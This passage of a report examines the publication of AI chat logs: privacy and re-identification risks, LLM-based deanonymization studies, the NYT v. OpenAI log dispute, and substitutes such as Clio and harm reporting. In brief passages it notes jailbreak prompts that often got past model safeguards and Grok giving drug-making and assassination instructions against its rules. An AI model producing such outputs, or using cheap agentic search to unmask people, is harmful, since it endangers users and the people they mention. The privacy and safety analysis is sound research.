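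So far, evaluators have been much freer to publish their conclusions than the evidence behind them. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the first major result of the new access, kept its main conclusions but lost most of its best evidence to redaction.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on October 8, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

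OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

Chan (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

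Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI's lack of detail makes its account harder to assess, although employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal.

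The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The researchers wrote that messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. If that is true, future investigators will learn less. At OpenAI, the investigators relied on staff to explain how the company had assembled the transcripts. Without those explanations, it would have been harder to discover that most of the activity was missing. The new whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably not help an employee who spoke to METR, because they cover only reports made to officials or within the company.

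OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing any confidential messages. It could say which rule it believes the researchers broke, and give its staff a written list of what they may discuss with evaluators and who can approve anything else. The company has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work will depend on employees knowing these rules.

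## Can users' conversations be published without exposing the users?

People often type things to a model believing that nobody else will read them, so publishing conversation logs raises a privacy problem that publishing agent transcripts mostly doesn't. If Heron's lab published its logs, outsiders could see what people use Heron for, how often it gives dangerous advice and whether it treats some users worse than others. But the lab probably couldn't publish ordinary users' conversations in full and keep them anonymous, because removing names protects people much less than it seems to.

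### How a few details single someone out

Re-identification means working out who a person is from records whose names have been removed. Suppose a user in a city of a million people tells Heron that she is a midwife, has twins and keeps bees. If one person in 2,000 there is a midwife, 500 people fit. If one in 50 of those has twins, 10 remain, and if one in 100 of those keeps bees, the expected number falls to 0.1, so she is probably the only person in the city who fits all three. None of these details is a secret, and software that looks for names and phone numbers would leave them all in.

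In August 2006, the research division of the internet company AOL put about 20 million searches online for researchers to study. More than 650,000 people had made these searches over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but all of one person's searches carried the same number, so anyone could read them together. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it, and it is still available.

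*New York Times* reporters identified AOL user 4417749 from her published searches (their account is quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, Schneier, 2006). The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in one local subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Those searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She recognised the searches when a reporter read some of them to her, and was shocked, according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*.

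### Film ratings as fingerprints

Two months later, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. Each record listed the films one subscriber had rated, with the scores and dates but not the subscriber's name. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, partly because the data covered only a sample of its subscribers.

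*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) tested that claim. The AOL reporters had looked for the person behind a record, but Narayanan and Shmatikov used a few facts about a person to find that person's record. Their program compared those facts with every record, giving more weight to obscure films because fewer people had rated them. It allowed for some wrong scores and dates. It reported a match only if one record fitted much better than the next-best match, which kept false matches rare.

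An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's film ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out, could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days, which a colleague could learn in a chat about films, were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, two ratings narrowed the candidates from 480,189 records to the equivalent of about eight.

The researchers also compared the Netflix data with the public film ratings of a few dozen users of the website IMDb. They found very strong matches for two of these users but could not confirm either. If the matches were correct, the Netflix data exposed opinions that one of the two had not shared on IMDb, including strong ones about political and religious films.

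The method worked because hardly any two subscribers had similar records. Conversations vary even more than lists of ratings, but in 2008 a program couldn't easily compare one person's free text with another's. That difficulty gave pseudonymous writers some protection for some years.

### Two public collections of conversations

Researchers have published large collections of real conversations with AI models. Two of the best known are *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023). Each team ran a website where people could use AI models for free without an account, and users let the researchers publish their conversations in return.

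| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024, with larger editions since | April to August 2023 |
| Size | 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses | 1 million conversations from 210,479 internet addresses |
| Models | Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models, most often the open-weight Vicuna |
| How users agreed | They accepted a data agreement, then confirmed in a pop-up that their data might be published | They accepted the website's terms of use |
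| What the researchers removed | Names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses that software could find | Conversations in which they found identifying information |
| What they kept | Times, country and state, browser details, a code for each internet address, offensive content | Unsafe and offensive conversations, with a label for each message |

WildChat obtained users' consent through a pop-up that was only about publication. This was more careful than relying on terms of use, which people routinely accept without reading.

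WildChat's codes create the same problem as AOL's numbers. Each code is a hash, calculated so that the same internet address always produces the same code. Zhao and colleagues wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to a user, since they had published only these codes and rough locations. That is a reasonable claim about the addresses but not about the text. They also acknowledged that the codes might let researchers link one person's conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, did so. Linking lets a reader combine details from separate conversations, which could help identify someone such as a midwife who mentions her job in March and her bees in June.

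Outsiders have learned a lot from these collections. Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two automatic detectors flagged more than 10% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, mostly for sexual content. They also found that people trying to get around a model's safeguards often pasted in prompts circulating online, one of which worked about 71% of the time. Zheng and colleagues turned 50 such attempts from their own collection into a safety test. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against a Llama 2 model with safety training and 74% of the time against Alpaca, which had none. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations to study how AI fails its users.

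Public data also lets other people check the results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* relied mainly on logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which its researchers couldn't release, so they repeated their analysis on WildChat.

The main scientific weakness is that people who let strangers publish their conversations aren't typical users. Zheng and colleagues' website mostly attracted hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched the same data for hostility towards models and found many adversarial and explicit prompts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users may have been poorer than most, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to write things that a normal account might not allow. Asking for consent therefore makes publication fairer but the data less representative, and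 a lab that published only volunteers' chats would not have published the full record.

### What people tell a chatbot

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) measured how much personal information remained in WildChat after its makers had cleaned it. They ran a commercial detector on 5,000 English conversations, no more than one from each internet address. It flagged something in more than 70% of the users' queries, most often the name of a person or organisation. It also flagged 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents. At least one real passport number had survived the cleaning.

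The 70% figure overstates how many people the data exposed. Many WildChat users asked for stories, and the detector can't distinguish a fictional character's name from a real person's. It also sometimes misclassified computer code as web addresses.

The figure understates the problem in another way. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics that ordinary detectors miss, such as sexual preferences and drug use, and found them in almost 15% of the conversations. When they checked samples by hand, GPT-4 was correct about 87% of the time. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The question contains nothing that identifies anyone, so a detector would not flag it, but the user could lose a job if an employer traced it to them.

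Nobody outside the labs can say whether these rates apply to ordinary accounts. Some people may have used WildChat for conversations they wouldn't have while logged in to ChatGPT. But people who have used the same private account for years may reveal more there.

*Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot's replies can also reveal who was using it. Journalists at two news agencies had asked WildChat's chatbot to write articles, which they often published within a day and with few changes. By comparing the replies with the agencies' websites, the researchers linked 78 conversations to 111 published articles. The same could happen to anyone who puts a chatbot's text online, for instance in a company biography or a eulogy. After the researchers reported this, WildChat's makers deleted those conversations from the public version, though not from copies people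 had already downloaded.

### Language models as investigators

Until recently, an investigator had to spend hours reading an anonymous text and searching for clues to work out who wrote it. Language models can now do much of this work. Several experiments in 2026 measured how well they do it, and the researchers withheld the prompts and other details that would help someone repeat the experiments.

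Three of these experiments used interviews from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025, after removing some identifying details. An AI had interviewed people about using AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search found the publication behind six of them. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Others only narrowed the search to a paper's authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

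Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the consent but, as of early January, had left the data online.

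Consent to publication is a serious defence, and Anthropic seems to have asked for it openly, but the interviews were more confusing. The interviewer told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. It asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result, which is hard to do without giving clues to their identity. Li also points out that the risk grows, because a scientist who described unpublished work becomes easier to identify once that work is published.

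In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. By their own checks, their system identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. To test the system on people whose identities they knew, they also took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their real names on LinkedIn. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

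A larger test went in the other direction, from known people to anonymous accounts. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. When they limited the system to high-confidence matches, 99% of which were correct, it found 45% of the accounts. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) returned to Anthropic's data in October and tried to match all 1,250 interviews to real people. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when they checked them. Nobody could confirm the identities, so they also had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified about 48% of those people.

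| Study | People it tried to identify | Correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists whom Anthropic interviewed | 6 publications | Some matches gave a group of authors, not one person |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists whom Anthropic interviewed | 9 | The researchers judged the matches themselves |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 | These users had made their identities public |
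| Wen and Li | All 1,250 people whom Anthropic interviewed | 43 | Missed matches are impossible to count |
| Wen and Li | 822 people behind artificial interviews | About 48% | The interviews drew on facts already online |

The high rates come from people who had put a lot about themselves online, so they overstate the danger to a typical user. The 3.4% is a better guide to the risk of publishing real transcripts, though it could be too low because it counts only the matches that these researchers found and could support. At that rate, attackers would identify 34,000 people if a lab published a million users' conversations. A published log could also reveal much more than one interview about work. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, Lermen and colleagues' system identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

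Both figures also leave out attackers who already know their target. A suspicious employer or a former husband would only need to find one person, and could recognise her by her job, her children and the way she complains about her mother.

### Do better redactions help?

Wen and Li tested several defences. They took artificial interviews that models had identified and hid the remaining names, such as those of organisations and places. At least one model could still identify 85% of the people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average success rate, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also mislead honest researchers. If a lab changed the midwife into a dentist, nobody could use her conversation to study how midwives use AI.

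Instructing the models to protect people's privacy reduced the success rate from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its search had already turned up the name. An attacker wouldn't give such an instruction, and two of the five strongest systems in the study used open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's supervision.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about getting AI companies to block these requests, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They say the models mostly use clues that a skilled human investigator would also notice. But the models have made each attempt cheaper, at $1 to $4. Trying to identify the user behind every internet address in the first full edition of WildChat would therefore cost between about $200,000 and $800,000. A government or a large criminal group could afford that. Most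 stalkers could not, but a stalker would only need to pay for one attempt.

### What users thought they had shared

In 2025, conversations from three major chatbots turned up in public after users pressed a button to share them, without anyone having to steal data or identify users.

ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could also tick a box to "make this chat discoverable". The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* describes fainter text underneath, which explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. Early reports counted about 4,500 such conversations on Google, some about mental health and relationships. The pages didn't name the account holder, but CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI didn't seem to have filtered out identifying details users had typed.

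Many users had misunderstood the box or ticked it by accident, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed out that users had to choose a chat and then tick the box, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. The company still decided that accidental sharing was too easy, so it removed the option and asked search engines to drop the pages.

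Later in August, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Pressing Grok's share button created a web page that search engines could find, and users got no clear warning of this. In some of the conversations that Fortune (2025) reviewed, Grok explained how to make an illegal drug and how to assassinate Elon Musk, both of which broke xAI's rules. The public therefore learned something important about Grok's safeguards from conversations that users hadn't meant to publish.

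Meta's AI app, launched that April, had a public feed called Discover. Conversations were private unless a user chose to share and then post them. By June, journalists were finding posts about medical problems and legal trouble from people who apparently didn't realise that strangers could read them. Some of these posts appeared under the users' own account names.

These cases show a problem with consent as well as with design. ChatGPT's users had to take two deliberate steps, much as WildChat's did. WildChat's users probably understood more, because a pop-up told them bluntly that their data might be published and they were using a research project rather than a private account. But someone can understand that a conversation will be public and still not foresee that a language model will work out who wrote it.

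### k-anonymity

Computer scientists have developed definitions of anonymity that require more than removing names. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it belongs to at least k records. Suppose Heron's lab publishes a table with each user's age group, region, occupation and main topic of conversation, and chooses k = 5. If the table has only one midwife in her forties in a region, the lab could change "midwife" to "health worker", or merge two regions, until at least five people share that description.

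This protects people less than it appears to. If all five health workers asked about divorce, anyone who knows that the midwife is in the group learns that she asked about divorce. The lab also has to decide in advance which details an outsider might know. That is barely possible for a table with four columns, but Narayanan and Shmatikov explain that k-anonymity fails completely on records as rich as film ratings, where an attacker might know any of the entries.

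A midwife's conversation with a chatbot might mention her twins, her bees and the name of her street, and contain an unusual spelling mistake. Any one of these details could identify her. To make her conversation indistinguishable from four others, the lab would have to delete nearly everything in it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to guess what an attacker knows. It limits how much the published result can depend on any one person. Imagine two versions of the lab's data, D and D′, which are identical except that D′ leaves out everything from one user. A method of publishing, M, satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

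Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, including her can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely as it would be without her. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped. The lab chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so including her can at most double or halve the chance of any result.

Suppose 1,000 people, including the midwife, asked Heron about divorce. Before publishing the count, the lab adds a random number, which is usually small and can be positive or negative. If the lab uses a standard method called Laplace noise with ε = 0.69, the published figure has a 6.25% chance of being 1,003 or more. If she hadn't asked, the true count would be 999 and that chance would be 3.125%, exactly half. A neighbour who sees a high figure therefore learns very little about her. If he thought there was a 10% chance that she had asked,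 the figure could raise that to 18% at most. The noise changes the count by only about 1.4 on average, which hardly matters to a researcher.

The protection weakens as a lab publishes more. Ten such counts about the same people could make a result up to 1,024 (2^10) times as likely with her data as without it, so the lab needs a privacy limit that covers everything it publishes, not just each figure. It also has to count people instead of conversations, or cap how many conversations it includes from each person. Otherwise someone who asked about divorce 500 times would change the total by 500, which a little noise wouldn't hide.

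Whole conversations can't meet this standard and remain useful. If the lab published the midwife's conversation word for word, that text would be certain to appear when her data was included and almost certain not to appear when it wasn't. No reasonable value of ε allows such a difference. The lab would have to scramble the text until it could almost as easily have come from data without her, and readers would then learn nothing from it. Lermen and colleagues point out more broadly that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases, not for text that a language model can interpret. Both suit counts and other aggregate analysis much better than transcripts.

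### People who never agreed to anything

Even a user who fully understands the risks can consent only for themselves. Thelma Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who identified her also learned something about them. In WildChat, Brigham and colleagues found that a journalist had pasted in a complete WhatsApp conversation with a source, including the source's phone number and details of their children's health. The journalist had accepted WildChat's terms, but the source and the children had not. Li noticed that some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews had criticised their colleagues, who had no say in whether Anthropic published the remarks.

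Removing names does little to protect the people users mention. Once someone has identified the midwife, "my husband" and "my older twin" each refer to one identifiable person. A lab could delete everything users said about other people, but little would be left of a conversation about a divorce, a sick parent or a bad manager.

Differential privacy can also fail to protect people whom users mention, because it normally limits only how much one user's data can change the published result. Suppose 30 pupils at a school each complain to Heron about the same teacher. Leaving out one pupil changes the total only from 30 to 29, so the lab could publish a fairly accurate count of complaints about her and still protect every pupil. The teacher, who may never have used Heron, would get no protection.

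A lab also can't always ask the people users mention for permission. It often won't know who they are, and contacting them would reveal that the user had been talking about them. A woman who asks Heron how to leave a violent husband could be in serious danger if the lab wrote to him for his consent. The lab would have to leave out her conversation and many others like it, so outsiders couldn't check Heron's advice in some of the cases where bad advice does the most harm.

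## What would it cost to release conversation logs, and what can stand in for them?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train AI models, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers also say that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles to users. OpenAI's conversation logs are the best evidence of how often this happens, and the publishers have spent more than two years trying to get them. Only the publishers' lawyers and experts would see the logs, but this case has tested the arguments about disclosing such logs more thoroughly than any other case has.

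### The fight over 20 million conversations

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of Enterprise customers. OpenAI began removing identifying details. It then said it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles, but the publishers wanted the whole sample.

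In a brief that November, OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case and might have asked about their immigration status or finances. OpenAI added that removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, citing the AOL user whom two Times reporters had identified. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the order to letting people who sue Google search the email of tens of millions of Gmail users.

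News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, answered that the privacy objection was a pretext for withholding evidence and that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. They also pointed out that Anthropic had produced five million records in a similar case, to which OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered those records.

The Times also resisted releasing its own logs, claiming reporters' privilege when OpenAI asked for the records of ChatExplorer, the newspaper's AI tool. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the request because the logs weren't relevant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025).

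Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on January 5, 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. National Law Review (2026) called the ruling a significant victory for the publishers. Stein relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see what remained. OpenAI had cited a wiretap case, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

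That reasoning may be legally sound, but it poorly reflects what users agreed to. They gave OpenAI their words to get an answer, and few could have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The ruling's rejection of OpenAI's plan to search first was better justified. A search finds only what the searcher thinks to look for, and OpenAI's first keyword search for the Hugging Face investigators missed most of the relevant activity.

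### Too many redactions, then an accusation

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation by the judge's rough count. Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but it still hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses.

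The publishers then learned that OpenAI had two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, from which it had already removed identifying details. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May OpenAI said that the publishers' experts had been able to access the larger collection on a computer since April 2025, which would mean the publishers had spent months demanding logs that were already available to them.

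In July, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. The publishers allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't search its logs for their articles, although it had built tools to do so. They also say it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together these are roughly 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from using the sample in its defence, and to find that the logs show ChatGPT repeating their work on a substantial scale.

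OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, included no decision on the motion as of November 25, though it mostly lists rulings in the company's favor.

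Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of early November, the judge had also not decided the main question of whether training on the articles was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has asked to file a brief supporting neither side, thinks the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the court makes the same distinction, the logs will matter a great deal because they show what ChatGPT reproduced.

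### Keeping what users delete

OpenAI normally erases a chat about 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, and days later she refused to reconsider, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recounts. Stein left the order in place in June despite OpenAI's privacy objections, according to Law360. Users could still delete a chat, but OpenAI was supposed to keep it. The duty to save new logs ended that autumn, although OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

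The publishers now say OpenAI went on deleting logs while the order was in force. In February 2026 Wang said that whether OpenAI had complied was still "an ongoing issue". If the publishers are right, OpenAI wasn't fully following the order while it complained about it in public.

Privacy law generally requires companies to keep less data, which can conflict with courts' need for evidence. The EU's data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their data, with exceptions for legal claims and for duties under European law. An American court order is not such a duty, so a lab with European users may have to rely on the legal claims exception and argue that it needs their chats to defend itself.

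Zero data retention avoids the conflict because the lab keeps no conversations. OpenAI says the 2025 order did not affect business customers with that arrangement. But outsiders then can't study those conversations. The lawsuit also gives customers a reason to ask for the arrangement, since opposing lawyers may be able to obtain whatever a lab stores.

Deletion also makes the remaining logs less representative. Someone who regrets describing an illness to Heron may delete the chat, and so may someone who used Heron to write threats, so researchers studying the remaining logs would underestimate both kinds of use. A lab could reduce the problem by counting topics and harmful replies during the 30 days before it erases a chat, and keeping only the counts. Users might reasonably object even to that, but it would be much less intrusive than keeping the text.

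Once a lab has published a chat, deleting it achieves little, because other people may have copies.

### What 20 million conversations would cost

Suppose Heron's lab wanted to publish a sample as large as the one in the Times case. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that a conversation averages 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, that using a model to find and remove identifying details costs $1 per million tokens, and that a person paid $30 an hour takes six minutes to read a conversation.

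| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One machine pass | 40 billion tokens at $1 per million | $40,000 |
| Human check of a random sample | 10,000 conversations, 1,000 hours | $30,000 |
| Human reading of everything | 20 million conversations, 2 million hours | $60 million |
| Storage of one copy | 160 gigabytes at 2 cents a month each | About $38 a year |
| Compensation for exposed conversations | 20,000 at $1,000 each | $20 million |

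The last line depends on how well the filter works. If 10% of the conversations contain identifying details, that is 2 million conversations, and a filter that misses 1% of them would leave 20,000 exposed. Both rates may be too low. The detector that Mireshghallah and colleagues ran on WildChat flagged more than 70% of users' queries, though partly because it counted fictional names. At 70%, the same filter would leave 140,000 conversations exposed.

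Having people check the conversations the filter flagged wouldn't help much, because the 20,000 it would miss are among the 18 million it would pass as clean, or about one in 900. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those 18 million at random would find about 11 misses, which is enough to estimate the total but would leave nearly all of them undetected.

A second machine pass would cost another $40,000. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would cut the 20,000 missed conversations to 200. But two models will often miss the same things, such as a rare job mentioned along with a village. If the second pass caught only half of what the first one missed, 10,000 exposed conversations would remain.

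A stricter filter would miss less but might make the data unusable. A thousand redactions in a 2,000-token conversation would be one for every two tokens, which may explain why Wang couldn't see how anyone would use OpenAI's first version. The calculation also covers only details that a filter can recognise. If attackers could identify people at the 3.4% rate that researchers reported for Anthropic's published interviews, they could find the users behind 680,000 of these conversations, assuming each user had only one.

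Emailing 20 million users to ask permission would cost little by comparison. If 5% of them agreed, the lab would have about a million conversations, but they would come from people who were unusually willing to share. The lab would also still need to protect anyone those users had mentioned.

Liability is the hardest cost to predict, and $1,000 per conversation is only a guess. Most people would never learn that a stranger had read their chat, but someone could lose a job or be found by a violent former partner. European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for serious violations, which would be $2 billion for a lab with $50 billion in revenue. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after subscribers sued over the first and American regulators raised privacy concerns.

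The Times case suggests that a legal dispute over conversation logs can cost far more than processing them. An OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take one person three to four weeks, working on it a fifth of the time. Yet OpenAI says it has spent millions of dollars producing evidence. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the Times had spent more than $28 million on all its litigation against AI companies.

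### When officials use chatbots

Public-records laws occasionally let outsiders demand the conversations themselves. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT logs obtained from the office of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. His department had refused a request for all his conversations because some were personal. It released the logs after the magazine asked only for conversations he had held as a minister.

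Later that year Cascade PBS and KNKX, public broadcasters in Washington state, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from officials in the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot to draft emails to residents, letters for a mayor and policy documents. State law let the cities redact exempt material, such as some personal information.

These releases worked because the public had a strong claim to see the records, and there were few enough for someone to review. Separating official from personal use is also easier to defend than relying on a filter to detect what might identify someone. But the method doesn't extend to ordinary users, who don't have to account to the public for what they ask. It also can't protect everyone, since a resident who complains to a city may not expect an official to paste the complaint into ChatGPT.

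### Five substitutes

For most users' conversations, a lab could give outsiders something other than the logs.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | Common uses, trends, patterns across many accounts | Rare events, or what was said in a particular conversation |
| Reports on harmful outputs | How often known harms occur and whether safeguards help | Harms that the lab didn't look for |
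| Secure access for researchers | Whether the lab's figures are right | The evidence itself, to anyone outside the room |
| Donated chats | Whole histories, with the donor's explanation | How common an experience is |
| Sealed archives | What happened, to later historians | Anything in time to help today's users |

### Counting without reading

Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024. It lets staff study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations:

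1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private information.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations.
5. Analysts browse the groups that remain.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew. On real conversations, it showed that programming was the most common use of Claude and exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Each of the network's conversations looked harmless alone, so a person reading a few might have missed the spam.

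OpenAI and outside economists used similar methods for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Models sorted about 1.1 million conversations into categories, and no researcher read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4% of all messages concerned programming. Claude's users evidently differ from ChatGPT's, so one lab's figures can't stand in for the industry's.

Dropping small groups protects privacy but hides rare events. If Heron told four people to take a dangerous dose of insulin, the group might be too small to appear. A topic count also wouldn't show whether Heron's medical advice was correct. The lab chooses the categories, and outsiders can't sort the conversations differently because they can't see them.

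Even aggregate analysis is easier to trust when a small public collection of logs exists to check the method. The OpenAI study used one such collection, WildChat, to test whether its models sorted conversations as people would, comparing the models' classifications with human ones.

### Regular reports on harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a more targeted substitute in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Social media companies already publish regular figures on harmful posts, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to do the same for harmful outputs. For each kind of harm, a company would report how it defines and detects it, how often it occurred, how the company enforces any rule against it, and how well the safeguards work.

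They had three kinds of harm in mind. A user might use a chatbot to hurt someone else, for example by making fake sexual images. A user might rely on wrong medical or legal advice. Or the system might produce something harmful that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person. Testing before release can't show how often these harms happen, because that depends on what people do with the model.

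Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a small sample is enough, which is true for common harms. If Heron gave dangerous advice in one in 1,000 medical conversations, experts who checked 100,000 of them would find about 100 cases and could estimate the true rate to within about 20%. If the rate were one in a million, they would probably find none. An AI model could make the search affordable by picking out suspicious conversations for the experts to check, but they would miss any cases the model missed.

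Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost of experts, the loss of competitive information, and the risk of embarrassment or lawsuits. The competitive objection has some force for detailed figures on use, which could help a rival design a product, but little for a figure such as how often Heron defames people. For open-weight models, they would ask the companies that host the models to report instead of the developers.

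OpenAI published something close to such a report in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. In a test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model responded as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

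Those numbers are far more informative than publishing nothing, but they leave out the most important rate, which is how often ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to somebody in real danger. The first is a count of people in distress, and the second comes from a test of hard cases. OpenAI also wrote the definition of a good reply, and outsiders couldn't see the conversations behind either figure.

### Letting researchers in

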